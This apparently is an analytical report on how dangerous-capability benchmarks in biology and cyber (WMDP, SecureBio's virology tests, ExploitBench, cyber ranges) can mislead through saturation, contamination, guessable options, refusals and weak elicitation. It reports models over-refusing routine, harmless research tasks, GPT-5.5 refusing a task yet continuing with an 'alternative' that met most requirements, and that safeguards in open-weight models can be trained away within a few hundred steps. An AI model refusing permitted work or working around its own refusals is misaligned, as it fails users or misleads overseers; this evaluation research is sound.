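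A high score on a saturated test still contradicts one defence of an undisclosed model, which is that it never learned the hazardous material or has lost it. Developers can filter such material out of the training data or remove it afterwards by unlearning. If a developer claimed to have done either and the model then scored 85%, the effort evidently failed, at least for the kind of knowledge WMDP covers.

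A very low score from an otherwise capable model would now be so unusual that a tester should look for an explanation before treating it as reassuring. Filtering or unlearning could explain it, or the model may have known the answers but not given them in a form the scoring software could read. Meta found that its models Llama 4 Maverick and CWM sometimes formatted their multiple-choice answers wrongly, so it had to use another language model to extract them.

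Saturation is a problem for developers as well as outsiders. By Ho and Berg's count in mid-2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They suggest that developers keep using the old tests because writing new ones is harder and because the scores allow comparisons between companies. Those comparisons become less informative as the scores converge.

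### Whether hiding the questions slows saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compared public and private tests among 60 widely used text-only benchmarks on many subjects, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups. But only four of the 60 were private, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from keeping questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

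The result is still plausible, because models can get better at the subject even when secrecy stops them from memorising the answers. SecureBio does not let people download the virology questions, yet the top score rose by 17 points in 19 months.

A test's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Akhtar and colleagues classed 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old as saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less prone to saturation because they can detect smaller differences between models. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, which is encouraging for the virology test, but having only 322 questions is a disadvantage.

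Their measure of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

S is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied, and 0.7 or more counts as high. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the formula calculates the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Small tests can therefore get a high S even when the top scores are well spread. If the top five virology scores ran from 61% down to 52%, S would be about 0.74, because the formula treats 322 questions as 18. The test would be classed as highly saturated even though the best model had missed more than a third of the marks. S also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so an outsider has to look at the scores themselves to tell whether models have mastered a test or are stuck on it.

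### Making old questions harder

Ivanov and Volkov tried to make saturated tests useful again without writing new questions. In one experiment, they asked models to answer two WMDP biology questions at once. Accuracy on the individual questions fell by about 1% of its original value for Mistral Large, 9% for GPT-4o and 32% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. (Another chart in the paper gives a range of 1% to 23%, which would be consistent if that chart uses percentage points.) When the models had to choose from a single list of combined answers, the drops ranged from 11% to 36%.

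In another experiment, they added city names as wrong options. For example, an altered question about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland includes Delhi and Kyoto among the options. Going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9–13%, and going to 26 lowered them by 11–17%. Fewer lucky guesses can't explain drops this large. A model that scores 85% on four options by knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest would still score 82% on ten, a drop of less than 4%, even if its guesses included the cities.

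These changes spread the scores out again, but the new differences have little to do with biological weapons. The models have the same knowledge of biology as before, and an attacker would ask one question at a time. A lower score on the altered test could therefore falsely reassure an outsider. Training also removes some of the added difficulty. After Ivanov and Volkov trained GPT-4o on paired chemistry questions, its drop on the biology pairs shrank from 8.5% to 5.3%. They expected reasoning models such as o3 to do even better, but did not test any.

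A more promising approach is to keep the questions as they are and concentrate on the hard ones. Ellison and colleagues, in their study for RAND, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 99% chance of getting right gives about one twenty-fifth as much. A test can therefore contain a thousand questions and still depend on a few dozen to tell the leading models apart.

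The WMDP questions that models still get wrong need checking by hand. As models improve, more of the questions they all miss will be ones with an error in the answer key, and a model that does badly on those may know the subject best.

### Harder successor tests

SecureBio has written several other tests, none of them public. Its *2025 in Review* describes them as covering different parts of the ability that matters for misuse. Two of them fill gaps that SecureBio deliberately left in the virology test.

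The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on methods that an expert panel considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, such as getting DNA into bacteria or detecting a particular protein in a sample. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks about practical work with a few groups of viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, including certain influenza viruses and poxviruses. Both use the virology test's format but have no images, so text-only models can take them in full, which is an advantage when judging open-weight models.

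World Class Bio, which SecureBio now calls World-Class Biology, requires a model to write its own answers, so it can't succeed by eliminating implausible options. The questions include designing experiments and predicting whether a finding in one species will hold in another. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

Within about a year, the expert baseline was of little use for judging leading models because they had overtaken the experts. SecureBio noted in its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 that earlier OpenAI models had already outscored the experts on all three tests. In Meta's results, even CWM, a fairly small coding model, matched the median expert on the two multiple-choice tests. The tests still separate models from one another, though. GPT-5.5 scored 65% on the pathogen test, while Meta's four models scored between 31% and 48%.

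GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but lower on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Progress on those two tests may have stalled, or changes OpenAI made to improve the model in other areas may have lowered these scores. The scores also exclude any questions the model refused, so the two models may have answered slightly different sets of questions. An outsider who relied on World-Class Biology alone might conclude that the newer model was less capable, while one who relied on the virology test might conclude the opposite.

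Any estimate of how long the virology test will last is a guess. If its practical maximum is about 90%, the top score would reach it in a little under three years at its average pace since o3, or in about two years at the faster pace since April 2026. Progress could slow well before then, as it did on WMDP, or a new kind of model could reach the maximum much sooner.

SecureBio has also moved towards tests in which the model carries out a task. In one of these, ReproBAIT, the model rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it, and its score is a percentage of the published tool's performance. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. A model can score above 100% by improving on the original, so the test can still separate models that have matched the published result.

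## Leaked questions, guessable answers and refusals

Even on a test that isn't saturated, a model's score can differ from its real ability. The score is too high if the questions were in the model's training data, or if the model can guess the right option from the wording. It is too low if the model refuses to answer, or if a filter blocks the question before the model receives it. An inflated score can cause a false alarm, but a score that is too low is more dangerous because an outsider may conclude that an undisclosed model is harmless.

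### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Researchers differ on what counts, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no agreed definition or standard method. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a scale that runs from mild cases, where a model has read descriptions of a test, to severe ones, where it has seen the questions with their answers.

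WMDP is vulnerable to the severe kind, because anyone can download its questions and answer key. A developer could train on them unintentionally, since companies collect training text from the web in bulk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on altered or partly hidden test questions raised performance almost as much as training on exact copies. It also cites a study of machine translation in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination than smaller ones.

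The other biology tests are less exposed. Ho and Berg note that the virology questions are meant to be impossible to find online. That test still isn't completely safe, because anyone who runs it on a company's hosted model sends the questions to that company. ProtocolQA starts from published protocols, so a model that has read the original might spot the planted error from memory.

*ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, points out that the hazardous knowledge in WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary training data. The biology questions come from published scientific papers. If a model trained on those papers answers correctly, it has the knowledge that WMDP is meant to detect, and an attacker could use that knowledge in other ways. A model that has only memorised the answer key gets the same score but is no use to an attacker.

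The effect of memorisation depends on how hard the test is. Suppose that a model would honestly answer a share t of the questions correctly, and that it has memorised a share m of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Its score is then

s = m + (1 − m)t

On WMDP, a model that would score 75% without having seen the questions would have to memorise 40% of them to reach 85%. On the virology test, memorising the same share would lift a model from 40% to 64%, above the best score of about 61% in late 2026. A leak would therefore distort virology scores much more than WMDP scores, which is a good reason for SecureBio to keep the virology questions off the web.

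### Checking for contamination from outside

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for passages that match the test. *WinoWhat* notes that this requires full access to the data and can miss rephrased questions. An outsider who has only a model's parameters can't run this search.

An outsider can look for signs of memorisation instead. Under one definition in the contamination survey, a model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the text from a shorter prompt. A tester could enter the first half of a WMDP question and see whether the model completes it word for word, including the options. An exact completion would be strong evidence of contamination, but failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because a model may recognise a question that it can't recite.

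Another check is to reword the questions, as *WinoWhat* did for WinoGrande, a public test of common sense. A model that relies on memorised wording should do worse on the new version, but the tester has to compare scores on the same questions before and after, and make sure the rewording hasn't made them harder.

Fresh questions avoid the problem, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. *Beyond the Black Box* cites researchers who tested models on competition problems released after the models' training data ended. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a similar biology test, OpenAI's Bio-Probe. It uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. Bio-Probe is internal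 to OpenAI, so outsiders can't use it to check another company's model. It is also small, and predicting experimental results is a different skill from the ones that WMDP and the virology test measure.

A tester can also compare scores on public and hidden questions. The best hidden set for WMDP would be the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld, but outsiders don't have them. SecureBio's non-public tests are a rougher substitute. In Meta's results, Llama 4 Maverick matched gpt-oss-120b on WMDP's biology questions but trailed it on the harder tests, most of which are private. Either contamination or saturation could produce that pattern. To tell them apart, a tester needs hidden questions that cover the same subject as the public ones and are about as hard.

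Nobody appears to have shown that any particular model trained on the questions in WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test or the other biology tests, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders can check so little. There is better evidence that the leading models' WMDP scores don't depend on leaks. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) cites 81.6% as GPT-4's biology score in Li and colleagues' original paper. GPT-4 got that score before anyone could download the questions, and many later models score only four to eight points higher. This argument doesn't cover small models, and contamination would be a serious possibility if one scored 85% on WMDP but did badly on every private test.

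### Options that give the answer away

A shortcut is a pattern in the answer options that lets a model choose correctly without the knowledge being tested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough check of WMDP for shortcuts. The study tested whether removing text about dual-use biology from the training data would leave a model ignorant of it, so it needed a test that didn't reward shortcuts.

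Researchers gave three open-weight models the four answer options for each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, but not the question itself. Random guessing would score about 25%. Llama 3.3 scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 50.1%. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been correct on only about 180, so they were evidently responding to many of the same cues.

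Contamination could also explain how a model answers a question it can't see, so O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. It still did best of the three models.

Answer length is one of the cues. Someone who always chose the longest option would score 46%, presumably because question writers tend to word the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. For example, in a question about what an enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, the correct option is the longest and most detailed.

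A model that knows nothing could therefore score 46% on WMDP biology instead of 25%. This changes the usual correction for guessing to

k = (s − 0.46)/0.54

where s is the score and k is the share of answers the model knows, assuming that the longest-option rule works equally well on the questions it doesn't know. Qwen-2.5-7B, the small model that beat the human experts with 73.5%, would then know about 51% of the answers, compared with 65% under the ordinary correction. For a score of 88.9%, the estimate falls only from 85% to 79%. Shortcuts matter most for weaker models, and the low score of an expert baseline leaves plenty of room for them.

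### What the cleaned versions of WMDP changed

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. One of them, WMDP-Bio Robust, drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. The three models' accuracy on the remaining questions, from the options alone, works out at 27% to 34%, fairly close to blind guessing. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the researchers removed the questions that all three models had got right that way.

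The other version, Verified Cloze, hides the options from the model. It has 1,076 questions, because 197 of the originals make sense only if the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The tester takes each possible answer separately and measures how probable the model finds its wording:

score of an answer = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

Here L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gives to the next token. Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice.

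The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents containing terms related to dual-use biology. The strong filter removed 8–9% of all documents, while the weak filter used a second check to restore some harmless ones.

| Version of the WMDP biology test | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Strong filter |
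|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 questions with the options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

The strongly filtered model scores 39.9% on the full test. The usual correction for guessing would suggest that it knows about a fifth of the answers, but it does no better than chance when the options are hidden. An outsider who relied on the standard test could believe that a model had kept dangerous knowledge when most of its score above 25% came from the multiple-choice format.

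The guessable questions still test some knowledge of biology. The strong filter cut accuracy on them by 24 points, which would not have happened if answering them took no biology. A model that knows about influenza can often tell which of four statements about the virus is true without seeing the question. Dropping these questions therefore removes some evidence of knowledge along with the cues. Hiding the options may also be too strict, because a model with partial knowledge can no longer rule out the wrong ones.

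In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested JEV, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It scored 85.2% on the full biology test and 80.1% on an 811-question version that they call WMDP-Bio-Robust. They describe the questions in this version as paraphrased. If so, the drop might point to contamination. But O'Brien and colleagues used the same name for a set they made by deleting guessable questions, without rewording any. If the 811 questions come from that set, the drop of about five points shows only that the remaining questions are harder to guess.

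### A virology test with fewer shortcuts

The Virology Capabilities Test makes guessing difficult because a model has to judge every statement in a question correctly. A model could still use patterns in the wording, for example if false statements tended to sound more absolute than true ones. SecureBio's revised version, VCT-v2, is more resistant to such shortcuts.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and VCT-v2 in SecureBio's tests. If shortcuts had accounted for much of its original score, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2.

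This is the best evidence that the leading models' virology scores reflect knowledge. But with around 300 questions in each version, a score of 61% has a margin of error of more than five points, so shortcuts could still have raised the original score slightly. The new version may also contain easier questions, which would hide a drop in the score. Weaker models, which have more to gain from guessing, might show a larger difference than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

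### The order of the options

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also tested whether the order of the options affects the answers. They gave JEV every biology and computer security question in WMDP four times, moving the options along by one place each time. A system that can identify the correct answer should choose it wherever it appears.

JEV changed its answer at least once on 37.4% of the security questions and 10.6% of the biology questions. Some of this was random, since its answers also varied on 9.2% of the security questions and 2.4% of the biology questions when the researchers sent the same prompt four times. The order of the options accounts for most of the rest.

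JEV's overall accuracy varied across the four option orders by only 0.8 percentage points on the security questions and 1.3 on the biology questions, because reordering produced about as many new correct answers as new mistakes. An outsider who needs only the total can largely ignore the order. The order matters more to someone comparing two models question by question, since some of the apparent differences could disappear if the options were reordered.

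JEV's low-confidence answers favored the first option. On security questions where it gave its answer a probability below 50%, it picked the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was correct only 21.8% of the time. It showed no such bias when the probability was 90% or more. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders removed much of the bias and raised the security score from 63.3% to 67.1%. The biology score rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance. Order effects therefore slightly lowered JEV's score, whereas the shortcuts in WMDP's wording raise scores.

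Reordering the options is also a limited check for contamination. A model that had memorised the letters in WMDP's answer key would score best with the options in their published order. JEV's steady totals show no sign of that, but a model that had memorised the text of the correct answers would also pass this check. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares say they can't rule out contamination. They tested only one commercial system, and a chatbot that reasons before answering may respond differently to reordering.

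### When a filter answers instead of the model

Agarwal's one-person audit of Kimi K3, carried out in August 2026 under the name Anzen Research, shows how far refusals can lower a score. Moonshot AI had released K3's parameters in July, so Agarwal could test the model through another company as well as through Moonshot's own hosted service. The tests on Moonshot's service had reasoning on and the company's filter active, while the other company ran the released parameters with reasoning off and no such filter.

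K3 answered 88.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly when run directly from its weights, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o in the same audit. On Moonshot's hosted service, K3 returned empty replies to 93.1% of the questions, so its score there would have been at most 6.9% if empty replies were counted as wrong.

A careful tester would notice a score that low, because blind guessing gives about 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result is easier to misread. It scored 26.4%, almost what a model with no knowledge of biology would get, but 757 of its 1,273 questions had been blocked, and it scored 65.1% on the other 516. Someone who saw only the first figure might think that Anthropic had removed that knowledge.

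WMDP doesn't seem to need such heavy filtering. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful training, notes that much of WMDP is benign specialist knowledge and that its questions are generally not classed as harmful requests. One asks about the advantages of a method for screening DNA orders, which is a safety measure. Filters often react to a question's topic, and even WMDP's harmless questions are on sensitive topics.

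Agarwal found the same effect on a separate set of prompts designed to measure excessive caution. K3 refused 4% of the harmless prompts when run from the downloaded weights and 70% on Moonshot's service. It refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts when run from the weights and 98% on the service. Results from the hosted service therefore largely reflect Moonshot's filter and are very weak evidence of what someone could get from the downloaded model.

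The audit's two setups differed in both reasoning and filtering, so comparing them can't show the separate effect of each. Agarwal published question-by-question results for the three comparison models, but not for K3's knowledge tests. The main finding is still convincing, because empty responses from a hosted service can't measure knowledge of biology. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after the WMDP tests, which suggests that an independent tester can lose access for running a standard benchmark.

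### Scoring only the questions a model answered

A refusal-corrected score leaves refused questions out of the calculation:

raw score = correct answers ÷ all questions

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ questions answered

For Sonnet 4.6, the raw score is 336 ÷ 1,273, or 26.4%, and the corrected score is 336 ÷ 516, or 65.1%.

The correction is fair only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Let r be the share it refused, A its accuracy on the questions it answered, and B the accuracy it would have had on the rest. Its score on the full test would have been (1 − r)A + rB, so the corrected score is too high by

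r(A − B)

The correction overstates ability when a model answers the easier questions and refuses the harder ones, which could happen if the most specialised questions also look the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly answers 65% of the questions it attempts and would have correctly answered 50% of those it refuses. The corrected score is about 5 points too high if the model refuses 35% of the test, and 13.5 points too high if it refuses 90%.

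Skipping questions may have raised two models' corrected scores in SecureBio's GPT-5.5 results. Only Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35%, had higher corrected scores on it than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing, is newer than both, and beat them on the virology test. However, the other two may also have scored higher because they are better at this kind of question.

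A score can also be too low. Sonnet 4.6's corrected score of 65.1% is suspiciously low, given that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 87.1% in Shanghai AI Lab's tests. Even if Sonnet 4.6 had answered all 757 blocked questions correctly, its total would have been only 85.9%. Perhaps the filter blocked mainly the easier questions. Sonnet itself may also have refused some of the others, and the scoring program may have counted those refusals as wrong answers. Agarwal's margin of error for this score, about 2.7 points, is also too narrow. It would be right for all 1,273 questions, but the margin for the 516 that weren't blocked is about 4 points.

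An outsider can account for refused questions by calculating the model's score if it had got them all wrong and if it had got them all right. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered and refused about 16%, so its score on the full test would have been between 53% and 69%. GPT-5.5's 53.2% is at the very bottom of that range, so GPT-5.2 Pro was probably ahead unless it would have got nearly all of the refused questions wrong. If a model refuses 90% of a test, the range is 90 points wide and the test is almost useless.

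Another option is to compare two models only on the questions both answered. This makes the comparison fairer, though the shared questions may still be unusually easy.

### Refusals that are hard to count

A model can refuse a task and still help with it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model uses specialised biological AI tools, and found that it sometimes declined a task and then continued with an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the model still earned marks. SecureBio's corrected scores leave out any run with a refusal, so they don't count this kind of help.

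Models also refuse harmless work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard to 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. An outsider therefore can't assume that the refused questions were the dangerous ones, which makes it harder to predict whether a corrected score is too high or too low.

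Refusals can change after a model's release, too. BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 prompts for measuring refusals, includes harmless prompts that a model should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score on these prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. Two people running the same test on the same hosted model a week apart could therefore get quite different raw scores.

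The best remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "railfree" versions, which have no external filters and no trained tendency to refuse. SecureBio also received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the railfree version refused nothing and scored 69.8%. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so a test of the public version would have shown no ability.

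Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without guardrails. SecureBio discloses which configurations it could use in each assessment and says publicly if its access was inadequate. With an open-weight model, an outsider can run the model without the developer's filter, as Agarwal did, and can train away most of the remaining refusals.

Raw scores with all safeguards on are closer to the help an ordinary user of a hosted service would get. Scores without safeguards are the relevant ones for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, or for judging any open-weight model.

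### Why an off-the-shelf score is a lower bound

Weak elicitation, like refusals, can make a test understate a model's ability. A model that doesn't refuse may still do worse than it could with more time, better prompts or the right tools. A tester usually tries one setup, but someone who has downloaded the model can try many and keep whichever works best, so the tester's result is a lower bound on the score that person could get.

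Small changes in prompt format can affect scores. Listing the options once, instead of twice as in the standard format, lowered JEV's score on WMDP's security questions by up to 4.7 points. Practice with the multiple-choice format raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models on the 868 harder-to-guess questions by about two points. The practice was further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biology terms filtered out.

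Reasoning settings can matter more on difficult questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its reasoning set to "xhigh", while Agarwal tested K3's parameters with reasoning off and without tools. Turning reasoning off probably made little difference to K3's WMDP score, which at 88.9% leaves little room for improvement. It could make much more difference on a troubleshooting test, where an outsider who compared K3 without reasoning to GPT-5.5 with reasoning would underestimate K3. SecureBio's public dashboard avoids this mismatch by using shared settings, but those settings may not produce each model's best performance.

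Search tools can supply knowledge that a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested their models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstracts. A low score on a closed-book test like WMDP therefore doesn't show that a model would be unhelpful to someone who lets it search the scientific literature. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, could stop a model from using the abstracts.

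Further training is the hardest part of elicitation for an outsider to account for. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can undo most existing safeguards in open-weight models within several hundred training steps. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A low score from a model protected this way is weak evidence of what it could do after brief further training.

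Models whose original training data had been filtered held up much better, and were still resistant after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A low score from such a model is better evidence of low ability, although the researchers concede that a determined attacker could train for longer. They think collecting good training material would be harder, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars. All the defences failed when the researchers combined further training with access to the abstracts.

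OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models further before release to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, but outsiders seldom have the money or expertise to do the same. Without that work, a low score for an open-weight model is evidence only about the model as released. To argue that the model is below a capability threshold, outsiders would at least need to turn on its reasoning, give it a search tool and try training it on the subject.

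Leaks and shortcuts may have inflated a high score, so it is not automatically a lower bound on the model's knowledge. Better elicitation doesn't remove that inflation. For example, a WMDP score of 85% could rise with more reasoning even if part of it came from choosing the longest option. An outsider therefore has to discount the inflated part of the score before treating the rest as the least the model can do. This is easier on VCT-v2 than on WMDP, because VCT-v2 has private questions and fewer shortcuts.

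## Cyber: knowledge tests against hacking tasks

Cyber is the best place to check whether a model that answers hazardous questions well can also do the hazardous work, because a tester can build a copy of a company network and tell the model to break into it without harming anyone. In biology, testers have to stop well short of the harmful act, so nobody can check directly whether a high virology score means that a model could help someone make a weapon.

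Kimi K3's score on a knowledge test suggested much more hacking ability than the model showed in practice. In Agarwal's audit, it answered about 95% of CyberMetric's questions correctly. But when British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks in attacking real software, it never gained full control of the target.

### From questions to simulated networks

Cyber tests range from multiple-choice questions to attacks that take a human expert many hours.

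| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Choose the right option | WMDP's security questions, CyberMetric |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Break a small, deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden piece of text | CyBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | ExploitBench |
| Simulated networks, or cyber ranges | Work through many connected machines to reach a goal | The Last Ones, Zero Energy |

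A capture-the-flag puzzle contains hidden text called the "flag". A model that produces the flag has almost certainly solved the puzzle, because there are no answer options to guess from. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult puzzles that CAISI, the US testing body, took from a training platform at Arizona State University.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The score is the share of available milestones reached, so a model can score 30% without completing any task.

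The Last Ones, a cyber range from AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that can solve each step as a separate puzzle may still lose track of the plan or stop partway through.

### Kimi K3 on both kinds of test

K3's CyberMetric score beats the 89% scored by the best of the experienced volunteers in the benchmark's human comparison, so the expert-baseline rule would flag K3. The results that UK AISI and CAISI published in July 2026 are much less alarming. The table also includes the American models' average ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

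| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Refusals don't explain K3's low scores, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. K3's true rate could range from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

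A low success rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If K3 has a 10% chance each time and attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Repetition is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert defenders.

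The assessors call their results preliminary. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so those scores measure the models' abilities rather than what customers can get from them. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberately planted route to the goal.

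An outsider applying the reference-model rule can use GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 scored about nine points lower, so the rule creates no presumption that K3 is High. But K3's score is much closer to GPT-5.5's than to those of the strongest models of July, and GPT-5.5 may have been well above the High threshold. The GPT-5.5 and K3 scores also come from separate reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other, so differences between test runs could explain a few points of the gap.

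### Why K3 might know more than it can do

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would include plenty of programming and general knowledge but very little exploit development. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary benchmarks and still be poor at hacking.

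The government testers did not examine this hypothesis. The Decoder argues that their results support it, because the American models, with safeguards off, showed abilities that outsiders could hardly have copied. But the same results would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into security work or had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that K3 typically matches or trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual tests, but also notices "some brittleness". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

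An older evaluation is also evidence against relying on an explanation specific to K3. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, alongside six others. All seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but their scores on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. K2 Thinking scored half a point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and 33.5 points below it on CyBench. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had the lowest MMLU-Pro score of the seven and the second-highest CyBench score. Copying from Fable can't explain any of these differences, although copying from other models might partly explain them.

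This may be largely because the questions are easy for current models. If every model of interest scores about 90%, the test cannot show a large difference in practical skill.

The cause of the gap still matters for predicting how much K3 could improve. If K3 mainly lacks examples of exploit development, someone who has downloaded its parameters might close the gap with modest further training on such examples. If K3 is poor at carrying out long plans, the gap would probably be harder to close.

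### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI evaluated these two open-weight models with both public tests and tests it had kept from developers. In PortBench, its own unpublished test, a model has to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the semi-private question set of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, off the web, though a few outside companies may have seen it. The table draws on the GLM-5.2 report and the DeepSeek evaluation that CAISI (2026) published in May.

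| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

The four models score within six points of one another on the science questions but differ by as much as 39 points on the hacking puzzles. Both sets are public, so secrecy doesn't explain this difference.

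Secrecy may matter when a model could have seen a public test's solutions in training. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which GLM-5.2 can't have seen in training, the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI, however, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Both cyber tests in that evaluation, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, are public. Leaked solutions could therefore have helped GLM-5.2, although CAISI reports no evidence that they did.

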